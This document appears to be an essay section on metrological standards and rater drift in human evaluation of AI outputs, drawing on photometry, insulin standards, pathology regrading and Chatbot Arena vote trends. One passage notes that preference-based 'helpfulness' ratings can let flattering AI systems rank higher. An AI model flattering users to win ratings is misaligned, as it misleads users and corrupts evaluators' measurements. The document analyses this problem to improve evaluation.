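The analyst has to hold something fixed, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with the comments. Pendrill and Petersson also look for their standard among the things people respond to. They treat the person as the instrument, and their standard is a task whose difficulty a large, representative group has established. In AI evaluation, the equivalent standard would be a stored set of replies with agreed values. Human judgment would supply those values, but no individual rater would be the standard.

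Pendrill and Petersson offer this in reply to Wilson and colleagues, who had argued that a standard in social science would have to include the particular sample of people who took the test, and would therefore be "of not much practicable use". The reply works only if other groups of people would have produced nearly the same values. Evaluators have to test that for each property, and the values can still go out of date. Two older fields have dealt with the same difficulty, one by recording average human responses in a fixed table and the other by storing a material.

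### The standard eye

A lamp's apparent brightness depends on its colour, because the eye is far more sensitive to green light than to violet or deep red. In the early 1920s laboratories disagreed about the size of this difference. Gibson and Tyndall, in *Visibility of Radiant Energy* (1923), tested 52 people at the US Bureau of Standards. Each person compared the brightness of two patches of light so close in wavelength that their colours looked almost the same, then repeated this in small steps across the spectrum.

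They combined their results with earlier ones, covering more than 200 people, to produce a single recommended curve that was not a simple average. From 510 to 550 nanometres they adopted the values of one earlier study, which lay close to several other sets. They then raised the values in the orange and red so that the curve still gave the right result for a standard carbon lamp. In the violet, where the data conflicted, they kept an older set of values "for lack of any good reason for changing them" and called them tentative.

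The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) adopted the curve in 1924. It now goes by the name V(λ) and gives the eye's relative sensitivity at each wavelength λ, with a peak of 1 at about 555 nanometres. To find how much visible light a lamp gives off, in lumens, a laboratory measures its power Φ(λ) at each wavelength and computes

luminous flux = 683 × ∫ V(λ) Φ(λ) dλ

Engineers can measure a lamp's light without anyone looking at it, using electrical detectors that respond as the average observer would. Hardis (2001), in a history also titled *Visibility of Radiant Energy*, describes how engineers came to build them.

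The tentative violet values turned out to be wrong. The physicist Deane Judd proposed a correction in 1951, but the original was so well established by then that his version never came into wide use. The CIE acknowledges that V(λ) underestimates the eye's response to blue light, and is studying whether to replace or supplement it. The current edition of the photometry standard keeps V(λ) and puts newer curves, based on the eye's cone cells, in an annex (CIE, 2023).

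The new curves may not be better for every purpose. At BIPM's *CCPR-CIE Expert Workshop on 100 years of V(λ) and Future of Photometry*, held in 2024, Jiaye Li of NIST reported that one of them predicted perceived brightness significantly better, especially in the blue. Dorukalp Durmus of Pennsylvania State University found that the existing standard performed well in half the trials, the alternatives did in around 20 per cent, and none of the curves did in the rest. Most light meters have sensors matched to V(λ), so a change would be expensive. Slides on the BIPM website include a discussion point on whether the benefits would be large enough to justify it.

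Averaged human responses have therefore served as a standard for a century. The table can't drift, and its users have accepted a known error so that they can compare results. The curve is a limited precedent for "helpful", however, because it describes a physical response that changes little from one generation to the next, while people's expectations of AI assistants could change within a few years. The table also covers every possible lamp, because the formula adds up the contribution of each wavelength. Nobody has a formula like that for replies, since the quality of an answer isn't the sum of the qualities of its sentences. An automatic judge therefore has to measure new cases, as a light meter does, without an equivalent table to rely on.

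### Medicines and stored preparations

Makers of biological medicines often couldn't isolate the active substance and weigh it. Early producers of insulin measured the strength of a batch by its effect on rabbits' blood sugar. Rabbits vary, so a unit based on their response varied too. In the 1920s an international conference and a League of Nations commission defined the unit instead as a fixed weight of a stored dry preparation of insulin. A laboratory could then test its own batch and the standard on similar animals and calculate the batch's strength relative to the standard.

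The World Health Organization runs this system for many vaccines, hormones and blood products. The number of units assigned to a preparation is a convention, so it can't be wrong, just as the old kilogram prototype couldn't have the wrong mass. When stocks run low, laboratories in several countries compare a replacement with the existing standard, and the organization assigns the replacement a value that keeps the unit as constant as possible.

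Pendrill and Petersson think reference materials may be the closest analogy for standards in human-based measurement. Evaluators could store a set of replies, assign a score to each, and have raters judge new replies alongside them. If the raters had become equally stricter about old and new replies, the change would cancel out when the two were compared, just as differences in rabbits' sensitivity cancel out when an insulin sample is tested alongside standard insulin.

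This method requires the things being compared to be similar. Two batches of insulin have a consistent ratio because both contain the same active substance. Suppose raters come to dislike flattery, and the stored replies contain a lot of it while the new ones contain little. The new replies will then score higher relative to the old ones, even if the first raters would have scored both the same. The stored set therefore has to resemble the replies that current AI systems produce, so it must be replaced regularly. Each new set has to be compared with the last, which adds some uncertainty each time.

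### Stating the uncertainty

Müller-Schöll (2025), in *Metrological Traceability*, argues that a result without a documented uncertainty isn't traceable, and that traceability can't be partial. Most AI benchmarks don't meet this requirement, however good their raters are. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Evaluators could do better with existing methods. A Rasch analysis gives a standard error for every reply and every rater. Pendrill and Petersson mention a common reliability target of 0.8, which corresponds to an uncertainty no larger than half the standard deviation between items. For categorical results, Possolo and colleagues suggest giving a probability for each category. A laboratory might report that a DNA base is adenine with 93 per cent probability, guanine with 4, cytosine with 2 and thymine with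 1.

It is much harder to say how far a reference has moved since the last check. Müller-Schöll compares traceability to the baton in a relay race, which picks up sweat and damage on every lap. A calibration describes an instrument only at the moment of calibration, and afterwards the user has to model how the instrument changes. Evaluators with a single round of ratings can't yet model that change.

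They could still state a very wide uncertainty, since traceability doesn't limit its size. But on Petrova and Burden's five-point scale, where a pass begins at 4, a traceable result with an uncertainty of one point either way would be of little use, because no one could tell whether a reply scored 3 or 4 had passed.

### When disagreement is information

Some researchers think it is a mistake to treat differences between raters as error, as we have so far. Sachdeva and Boudol note that people can reasonably disagree about subjective rubrics, and point to two papers that take this view: *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation*, by Basile and colleagues (2021), and *The "problem" of human label variation*, by Plank (2022). On this view, a split among raters may show that a text is ambiguous or that it affects people differently. Four raters who all give a 3 have the same average as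 two who give a 1 and two who give a 5, but a reference value of 3 matches only the first group's ratings.

Correcting for severity can make the loss worse. According to Sachdeva and Boudol, earlier research found that raters labelled comments differently when the comments targeted a group they identified with. If those raters recognised threats that others missed, adjusting their scores towards everyone else's would discard some of the best evidence in the data.

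This objection is weak for "correct", because if three raters out of ten accept a faulty proof, those three are mistaken. It is strong for "safe", especially where a reply is harmless to most people and dangerous to a few. It rules out a single reference value, but an evaluator could instead define the property as the share of a specified population who would call the reply safe.

Such a share means something different from the DNA laboratory's list of probabilities, though the two may look alike. The laboratory's probabilities express doubt about which base is at the position, and better data would reduce that doubt because there is only one. If 60 per cent of people consider a reply safe and 40 per cent don't, more ratings will measure the split more precisely without making it smaller.

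Measuring a split takes many more raters than measuring an average. If three out of five raters call a reply safe, a 95 per cent interval for the population share runs from about 23 to 88 per cent. With 120 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 per cent. The hate speech collection includes 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each, so this is feasible for a small stored set but not for every reply an evaluator wants to score. Someone also has to decide whether 60 per cent is safe enough, which can't be determined by measurement.

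### A sound chain to the wrong property

Human verdicts could meet all four conditions and still mislead, because traceability is separate from validity, which is whether a result measures what its users care about. Possolo and colleagues warn that a traceable result may not be fit for its purpose. In photometry, for example, the CIE acknowledges that two lamps of different colours can have the same measured luminance without looking equally bright. A customer who wants equally bright lamps therefore cannot rely on their luminance certificates, even if the certificates are accurate.

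Evaluators can make the same mistake by asking raters which reply they prefer and publishing the result as "helpfulness". If the raters like replies that agree with them, flattering systems will rank higher. Checking the judge against the same raters again won't reveal the problem. Evaluators need evidence from outside the chain, such as whether people who received the highly rated replies went on to solve their problems. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 per cent of the articles they reviewed offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

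The hate speech study shows how easily a scale can measure one property in place of another. Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the nine language models' ratings alone, and it ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (rank correlation 0.916). But relative to the milder questions, the models set a much higher bar than people did for agreeing that a comment dehumanised its targets or called for violence or genocide, apparently because they read those questions more literally. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758), even though the answer options did not work as an ordered scale in their ratings. An evaluator who looked only at the agreement and the correlation would have little reason to suspect that the scale had changed meaning for the most extreme comments.

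## Telling drift from noise and from justified change

An evaluator who collects a second round of ratings will find that some verdicts have changed, and has to work out why. A rater who passed a reply in March may fail it in June because she is tired, because she has come to expect more of AI systems, or because she has since learned that its advice is dangerous. Tiredness should average out over many ratings. The evaluator may want to correct for her higher expectations, but correcting for her new knowledge would be a mistake.

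### Five reasons for a new verdict

A simple model helps to keep the reasons apart. Suppose a rater passes a reply if

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *e* > *c*

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the reply's accuracy and kindness, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights she gives them, *e* is a random amount that differs every time she rates, and *c* is her acceptance threshold, the quality a reply must reach before she calls it acceptable. Nobody does this sum consciously, but it describes many verdicts reasonably well.

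Random variation is a change in *e* alone, a moved threshold is a change in *c*, and changed weights are a change in *w*₁ and *w*₂. On a numerical scale without a pass mark, the equivalent of a moved threshold is a change in leniency, which shifts every score by about the same amount.

Suppose the rater weights accuracy and kindness equally and passes any reply that scores above 6 out of 10. A blunt reply with 9 for accuracy and 4 for kindness scores 6.5, and so does a gentle reply with 5 and 8, so both pass. If her threshold rises to 6.8, both fail. If she instead keeps the threshold at 6 but weights accuracy at 0.7 and kindness at 0.3, the blunt reply rises to 7.5 and the gentle one falls to 5.9, so only the gentle one fails.

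When the pool of raters changes, the average verdict can move even if no rater has changed their mind, because new raters may weigh criteria differently and set different thresholds.

The formula has no separate term for a justified revision, which is a change someone makes to the threshold or the weights for a good reason, such as evidence that a popular health tip harms people. Such a change meets the bare definition of drift, and we can't distinguish it from an unjustified one by the verdicts alone.

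| Reason for the new verdict | Observation that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| Random variation | Over many repeated verdicts, changes in opposite directions cancel out |
| Moved threshold | The same people's verdicts shift in one direction, mostly on borderline items, and the items keep their order |
| Changed weights | The same people become kinder to items that are strong in one quality and harsher to items that are strong in another |
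| Changed pool | The average shifts, but people who took part both times give much the same verdicts as before |
| Justified revision | Evidence from outside the ratings, such as what later happened to patients or users, favours the new verdicts |

Most of these observations require the same people to judge the same items again under similar conditions. The time of day can matter a good deal. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. The paper also reports nine people in an image-labelling dataset who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. An evaluator who held one round early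 and the next late could mistake such a change for a new standard. Holding both rounds at the same hour and shuffling the items reduces this risk.

### The Duke study of research ideas

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether experts give the same item the same rating twice. They recruited 63 active researchers from six departments at Duke University, of whom 21 were faculty and the rest postdoctoral fellows, graduate students or research staff. Each participant rated seven research ideas in each of two waves, a median of 23 days apart. Six of the ideas came from a language model. The seventh, a control taken from a recent paper in the participant's field, was the same in both waves. Participants did not know that an idea would be repeated, and all the ideas had the same format, so the control did not stand out by its layout. Participants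 scored each idea on eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and overall from 0 to 10, giving 7,938 ratings in total.

The overall scores for the control had a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone gave the same score twice and 0 that the first score did not help predict the second. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one person's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points on the 10-point scale to show with 95 per cent confidence that her opinion had changed. Reliability was lowest for clarity (0.28), which had only three possible scores.

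The control's average score rose by 0.44 points (95 per cent interval −0.12 to 1.01), which was not statistically significant. A change at least this large would occur about 12 per cent of the time if there were no real shift. The result also depends heavily on a few people. Leaving out one participant, whose score must have gone up by eight or nine points, reduces the rise to 0.31. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis under eight different outlier rules, and the rise was significant in only one, which left out three people.

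The study gives stronger evidence of noise than of drift, despite its title. The shared rise of 0.44 points accounts for only about 4 per cent of the mean squared change in individual scores. The rest comes from people changing by different amounts. Two ratings each are too few to tell how much of this was chance and how much was individuals changing their minds.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much weight each of the eight qualities carried in the overall score in each wave. They found no significant change and concluded that the researchers' priorities had remained stable. That may be right, but a study of 63 people could easily miss a modest change in eight weights.

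They then used the control to check whether tuning had improved an AI system. For each researcher, a language model had produced 100 ideas, and an automatic judge chose six of them for the first wave. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the judge to fit the human ratings from that wave and had it choose six ideas from the same 100 for the second wave. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher, which looks like a gain from tuning. The gain vanished when they subtracted each person's change on the control from that person's change on the AI ideas. The corrected figure was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

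That interval also includes a gain of 0.29, so the correction doesn't show that the tuning failed. It relies on a single noisy change per person, and it assumes that anyone who became more lenient towards the control became equally lenient towards the AI ideas. The repeated AI ideas give some reason to doubt this assumption. On average, 2.78 of the six AI ideas appeared in both waves. The raw gain was 0.57 points among the ideas that appeared only once, against 0.29 among all of them. A rough calculation suggests that the repeated ideas' scores hardly changed on average. If the researchers had become more lenient in general, those scores should have risen along with the control's.

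A separate group of 24 non-faculty participants rated the same seven ideas in both waves. Their scores rose by an average of 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that familiarity with the survey doesn't raise scores by itself. The interval is compatible with no drift, but also with a rise of 0.44.

The study's practical advice applies whether or not there was drift. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every round and reporting how consistently people rate them. Without the control, they would have reported a gain of 0.29 points and not known how easily the raters' inconsistency could produce one.

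### Repeated judgments of AI outputs

People are also inconsistent when they judge replies from AI systems. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, one that used stored information about them and one that did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same reply 68.0 per cent of the time. They did so for 73.9 per cent of the 46 pairs where they had first called a reply "much better" and 58.6 per cent of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs the difference could be due to chance.

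Suppose a person comparing two replies picks the one she really prefers 80 per cent of the time, leaving ties aside. If she judged the same pair twice, her choices would agree 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An automatic judge that always picked the reply she really prefers would match only 80 per cent of her individual choices, and her own inconsistency would account for all the mismatches.

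Agreement rates of this kind measure noise and can't reveal drift. The figure would be 68 per cent whether the changed choices went equally in both directions or all went towards replies that used stored information. An evaluator looking for drift has to report the direction of the changes as well as their number.

Some ratings may not express an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched two collections of human ratings for people who had contradicted themselves. In one, they found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had scored a routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers people give when they have no real opinion. Because they selected the 44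 cases for inconsistency, these figures can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are.

Their second collection, in which people rated how harmful a prompt was, gives a better idea of that. It has no repeated prompts, but some are rewordings of others. In 281 comparisons between such prompts, the ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. One person gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

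Inconsistent raters may also differ from the rest in how strict they are. In this collection, the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who screened raters more carefully in the second year than in the first could find that the same prompts received higher harm ratings, although no rater had changed her mind. Comparing only the people who took part in both years would reveal that the increase came from a change in the pool of raters.

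### How many raters a test for drift needs

Because individual ratings vary so much, it takes many of them to detect a modest shift in the average. The number depends on *d*, the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If each rater judges one repeated item, a study with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift at the 5 per cent significance level needs about

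*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 7.84 / *d*²

raters, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection, known as the study's power. In the Duke study *d* was 0.198, which is 0.44 points divided by a standard deviation of about 2.2. That gives 7.84 / 0.0392, or about 200 raters. With 63, the chance of detecting a shift of this size was only about one in three. If the real shift was half as large as the observed one, the number needed would be four times as high, about 800.

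Giving each rater several repeated items can reduce the number. For *k* items per rater it becomes

*n* = 7.84 × [*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*] / *d*²

where *ρ* is the correlation between one rater's changes on different items. If each rating varies on its own, *ρ* is 0, and five items from one rater are as informative as one item from each of five raters. If a rater is in a better mood on the second day and scores everything higher, her changes go together and *ρ* is above 0. More items then measure her own shift more precisely but add little about anyone else's. For *d* = 0.198, the formula gives these numbers of raters:

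| Repeated items per rater | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.2 | *ρ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 40 | 72 | 120 |
| 10 | 20 | 56 | 110 |

Repeating more ideas seems to have narrowed the interval at Duke. It was 0.75 points wide for the 24 people who rated seven ideas twice and 1.13 points wide for the 63 who rated one idea twice. Zhang and colleagues used only one control to avoid tiring people, since the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. But a seven-idea survey with three repeats would take no longer than one with a single repeat.

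A second round of Petrova and Burden's ratings wouldn't need to be much larger than the first. Suppose all 50 raters judged the same five conversations again. If *ρ* were 0.2 and individual scores changed with a standard deviation of one point, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average shift of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. That is less than half the typical gap between the raters and the automatic judge. Detecting a change in how much weight raters give to particular qualities would take more conversations, and these would have to differ in the qualities whose weights might have changed.

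### When bad examples become rare

Even with enough data to rule out noise, an evaluator may struggle to tell what kind of change has occurred. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Students who saw the same mix of colours throughout judged the dots as they had at the start.

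The effect persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered them money to be consistent. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. The effect also appeared in more complex judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

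The dot judgments clearly show a moved threshold. The change went in one direction, so it was not random, and the same people made the judgments throughout. Comparison with the students who saw a stable mix rules out tiredness and practice. People are also unlikely to have changed how they weighed different qualities, because the dots differed in only one. That last argument is weaker for research proposals, since people may have started to pay attention to different ethical problems.

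Whether such a change is a mistake depends on the purpose of the judgment. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper who finds few yellow bananas should accept speckled ones as ripe, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. Gilbert told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that the effect sometimes makes perfect sense, as with an emergency room doctor. On a quiet night, the doctor can reasonably see patients who would have to wait on a busy one.

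A developer who wants to fix the worst replies of the week can use a relative standard, even if "worst" becomes milder over time. A leaderboard that compares this year's systems with last year's needs a fixed standard. As systems improve, raters see fewer serious failures and may begin to fail replies for faults they would once have overlooked. The pass rate would then understate the improvement.

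The effect can also go the other way. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the better-known finding in visual search, including medical screening, that people miss more targets when targets are rare, largely because they become more reluctant to report one. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people identify cancerous blood cells, the direction depends partly on whether people learn after each case if they were right. Evaluators therefore can't correct for the effect with a fixed adjustment, but they could keep the share of bad replies constant by adding enough bad replies from earlier rounds to each new one. In Levari's experiments, people did not change their standards when the share of targets stayed constant.

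### Criteria that form during grading

People may also discover what they want only by looking at examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), an early study of this problem, nine developers graded a language model's lists of the names in a set of tweets, giving each list a thumbs up or down. A tool turned their criteria and grades into automatic checks. More than half of the developers changed their criteria as they went along.

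Some of these changes were new criteria that the developers wanted after seeing a new type of bad output. In the model above, this is a change of weights, because a quality that had no weight now has some. Other changes reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns, which amounts to a lower threshold.

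Judging whether the changes were justified is harder. A developer who notices that some lists contain "#Nike" and others "Nike" has learned something about the task, and her new rule for hashtags may state what she wanted all along. A developer who relaxes a rule because the model keeps breaking it may only be getting used to poor work. To tell these cases apart, each developer could regrade her first outputs under the new rule and check both sets of grades against the purpose of the lists. If a program needs every entry to be a proper noun, a rule that only requires most entries to be proper nouns is worse, no matter how many outputs led her to adopt it.

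*Who Validates the Validators?* argues that people's criteria may not settle even with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see. On this view, replacing the model can change the standard as well as the outputs. The evidence comes from nine people in single sessions, and the argument applies more to people who write their own criteria than to raters who receive a finished rubric.

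One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was acceptable, to be consistent with earlier grades. People who remember their previous verdicts can therefore make a standard look more stable than it is. Hiding the earlier choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, helps only if people have forgotten them, and three days may not be long enough to forget.

### Old biopsies and newer grading habits

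Pathologists grade prostate cancer with the Gleason score, which depends on how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. A higher score suggests a more aggressive cancer. Hospitals keep the slides for years, so a pathologist can grade the same tissue again much later. *Low-risk prostate lesions* (Semsarian, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed four studies that regraded old slides, and in all of them the later scores tended to be higher.

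The largest of these studies, by Peter Albertsen and colleagues (2005), covered 1,858 biopsies from 1990 to 1992. One specialist graded them again between 2002 and 2004 without knowing the original results. Of the 454 biopsies that had first received a 6, the specialist gave 171 a higher score and 22 a lower one. Random variation can't plausibly explain such a lopsided result, but a change in who did the grading could, because the specialist had not made the original diagnoses.

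A much smaller study by Smith and colleagues (2002) addresses that objection. In 2000, two pathologists regraded slides they had graded between 1989 and 1991, again without seeing the earlier results. They raised the scores of 8 out of 23 biopsies and lowered 2. A change of pathologists can't explain the difference, but chance is harder to rule out. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11 per cent of the time. The case for drift therefore depends on combining this study with Albertsen's, which rules out noise.

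Semsarian and colleagues attribute the trend to explicit changes in the grading rules and gradual changes in the thresholds pathologists used in practice. A 2005 conference widened the definition of one of the more serious tissue patterns. Both regradings took place before then, so pathologists' habits must have shifted before the rule changed.

The shift could make treatment appear to have improved. In Albertsen's study the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. The death rate adjusted for Gleason score was 28 per cent lower with the new scores than with the old ones, although the patients and their outcomes were the same. Moving the more serious cases out of a low category improves its average survival, and it also improves the higher category's average if those cases are milder than the ones already there. Albertsen told Urology Times that anyone using historical patients for comparison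 should have the old slides reread.

None of this settles whether the newer scores were better, but researchers can check them against evidence from outside the grading, namely what happened to the patients. For *Major shifts in the treatment and prognosis of prostate cancer* (2007), Berney, Fisher and colleagues had a panel of specialists regrade biopsies from 1,789 British patients diagnosed between 1991 and 1996, none of whom had been treated with surgery or radiotherapy. The revised scores were generally higher and predicted survival better than the originals. *Changes in Prognostic Significance and Predictive Accuracy of Gleason Grading System* (2007) also found that scores predicted outcomes better in a more recent group than in an earlier one, although the two groups were made up of different patients.

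These results support the new scores but not necessarily the upward shift. Adding one point to every patient's score would leave the patients in the same order and predict their survival no better than before. For the prediction to improve, the panel must have ranked some patients differently. It may have given more weight to the features that matter, or, as a group of specialists using agreed criteria, it may have made fewer random errors than the original pathologists. Berney has also written that the 2005 changes to the scoring rules were not fully validated. A revised standard can therefore be better overall even if part of the change was drift.

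## Why absolute verdicts can drift while comparisons hold steady

When a pathologist assigns a biopsy a Gleason score of 6, she gives an absolute verdict by comparing the tissue with a standard she holds in mind. She could give a comparative verdict, such as which of two biopsies looks more aggressive, without that standard. In theory, a change in her standard should alter her scores but not her comparisons. A website where the public votes on AI systems has provided a large test of this.

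### A model of the vote

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, describe a voter who judges two answers to have quality *q_a* and *q_b* and has an acceptance threshold *r*. If both qualities are below *r*, she rejects both answers. Otherwise she picks the better one.

Suppose systems A and B each answer six questions, and the voter's threshold rises from 5 to 7 on a 10-point scale:

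| Question | Quality of A's answer | Quality of B's answer | Vote at threshold 5 | Vote at threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | A | A |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | A | A |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | B | B |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | A | Both bad |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | A | Both bad |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | B | Both bad |

She never rejects both answers at the lower threshold, but she rejects both half the time at the higher one. Yet A wins two-thirds of the decisive votes (those that favour one answer) at each threshold, with four out of six at the lower and two out of three at the higher.

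The share doesn't have to stay the same. If A had given the better answer to question 6, its share would have fallen from five-sixths to two-thirds, because the higher threshold would have removed only votes that A had won. Chen and colleagues therefore predict a steady ranking from an older psychological theory rather than from the model. The theory is that people can choose between two things side by side without holding a reference in mind.

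The voter would also cast the votes in the last column if she kept her threshold at 5 but read more carefully and found flaws that took two points off every answer. Chen and colleagues call her "pickier" in either case.

### Sixteen months of votes on unchanged models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. The site later became LMArena, which tells visitors that they may find both responses "aren't up to your standards" and adds "You decide", so each voter sets her own threshold for calling both answers bad.

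Many of the models on the site never changed. Some were dated versions that their makers had promised to leave alone, and others had published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues left out 23 model names that could refer to a changing product. That left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models, from May 2023 to August 2024. They then fitted

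chance of "both are bad" = *α_p* + *β* × months since May 2023

where *α_p* is a separate level for each pair *p*. Because every pair has its own level, the arrival of better or worse models can't affect *β*, which depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed.

| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
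| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

"Both are bad" rose by 1.71 points a month, which is large for a category that averaged 17.1 per cent of votes. Over the 2024 data, the total rise was about 14 points. In the same period, the stronger model's share of decisive votes could have moved by at most about 1.9 points in either direction (a 95 per cent interval), where the stronger model is the one with the better overall record on the site.

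The direction of the trend is more certain than its speed. Voters cast 92 per cent of these votes in 2024, and the typical vote compared two models that were on the site together for only about two months, so the trend combines many short, overlapping periods. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall. Among pairs that were on the site together for at least six months, the share rose by 1.10 percentage points a month.

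Comparisons were less steady in 2023. In the first months, the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell as low as 9.4 points below its May level. From December on, it stayed between 4 and 6 points below. The early figures come from few votes on a small set of models, so they may be weak evidence about comparisons in general. Still, the evidence for a steady ranking begins only in December 2023.

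None of this is visible in the raw figures for the whole site. "Both are bad" made up 19.4 per cent of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. Over the same period the models improved so much that an average model from the last month would be expected to score about 78 per cent against an average model from the first, counting a tie as half a win. Anyone who tracked only the rejection rate would have seen no sign of this improvement.

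### Harder questions, changed models or a changed website

Visitors may have rejected more answers because they asked harder questions. The public log contains no text, but it records each question's language and length, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven difficulty tags that one language model assigned to every question by the same criteria. Adjusting for question content and conversation length lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. For easy English questions with no follow-up, the trend is 1.30 points a month.

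These measures are crude, and together they explain about 2 per cent of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen and colleagues estimate that unrecorded features of the questions would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to account for the whole trend. That estimate assumes that even perfect information about the questions would explain only 2.6 per cent of the variation. If it could explain 10 per cent, and the unrecorded features mattered as much as the recorded ones, the trend would fall to 0.98. At 23 per cent, it would fall to zero. Votes on identical questions would show whether differences between questions cause the trend, but the closest substitute, a set of frequently repeated questions, gives a trend of 1.61 with an interval that includes zero.

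A company can change how it runs a model without changing the model itself, for instance by giving it new background instructions or a shorter limit on its answers. Such changes often affect the length of answers, so Chen and colleagues checked 40 models and found that length was stable in only eight. For pairs drawn from those eight, "both are bad" rose by 1.16 points a month. This is less than the overall rise, so changes in how models are run may explain part of the trend, although these pairs also differ from the rest in age and strength. For pairs of dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the rise was 1.41 points a month.

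The website changed too. Its public code shows 56 changes to the voting page, eleven of them major. Chen and colleagues allowed the level of "both are bad" votes to jump at each change and measured only the trend between changes. That trend was 2.61 points a month between major changes and 1.03 between changes of any size. The jumps at major changes averaged 1.6 points, the same as at comparison dates with no major change. They dated each change by when programmers recorded it, which may not be when visitors first saw it.

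In the last week of the data, from 7 August 2024, daily traffic rose by almost a third and "both are bad" jumped by 8.7 points. Such an abrupt jump doesn't look like a gradual rise in standards. Different visitors or questions seem a likelier cause than a sudden change of taste. The trend without that week is 1.56, so the finding doesn't depend on it.

### Returning voters and newcomers

Individual voters became more likely to vote "both are bad" over time, so sceptics replacing early enthusiasts cannot alone explain the drift. Among 24,508 voters whom the log covers for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.90 points a month. In a stricter test, which used only the 11,642 votes in which the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the share rose by 2.30 points a month.

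Newcomers had also become stricter. The likelihood that a person would reject both answers on their first recorded vote rose by 1.25 points with each later month of arrival.

The log identifies voters by network address, which weakens both results. Several people may share an address, and a regular visitor with a new one would look like a newcomer. Even when the voter is the same, the questions may get harder, since people may ask more of AI as they learn what it can do. Adjusting for the recorded features of the questions barely changes the result of the strict test (2.24), but the missing text limits this check too.

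Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as AI in general improved. They draw on adaptation-level theory, in which people judge a thing against a reference built up from everything similar they have experienced. This would explain why newcomers started out stricter, since many had presumably used good AI systems elsewhere. It also fits the finding that meeting a strong model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, as one might expect if the reference builds up slowly.

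Levari and colleagues' work on dots and faces suggests a related mechanism, in which people widen their idea of a bad answer as bad answers become rare. The votes can't distinguish the two mechanisms, or show that exposure to better AI was the cause at all. The average quality of models on the site rose almost linearly with time (a correlation of 0.99), so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the votes equally well.

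### A drift shared by nearly all models

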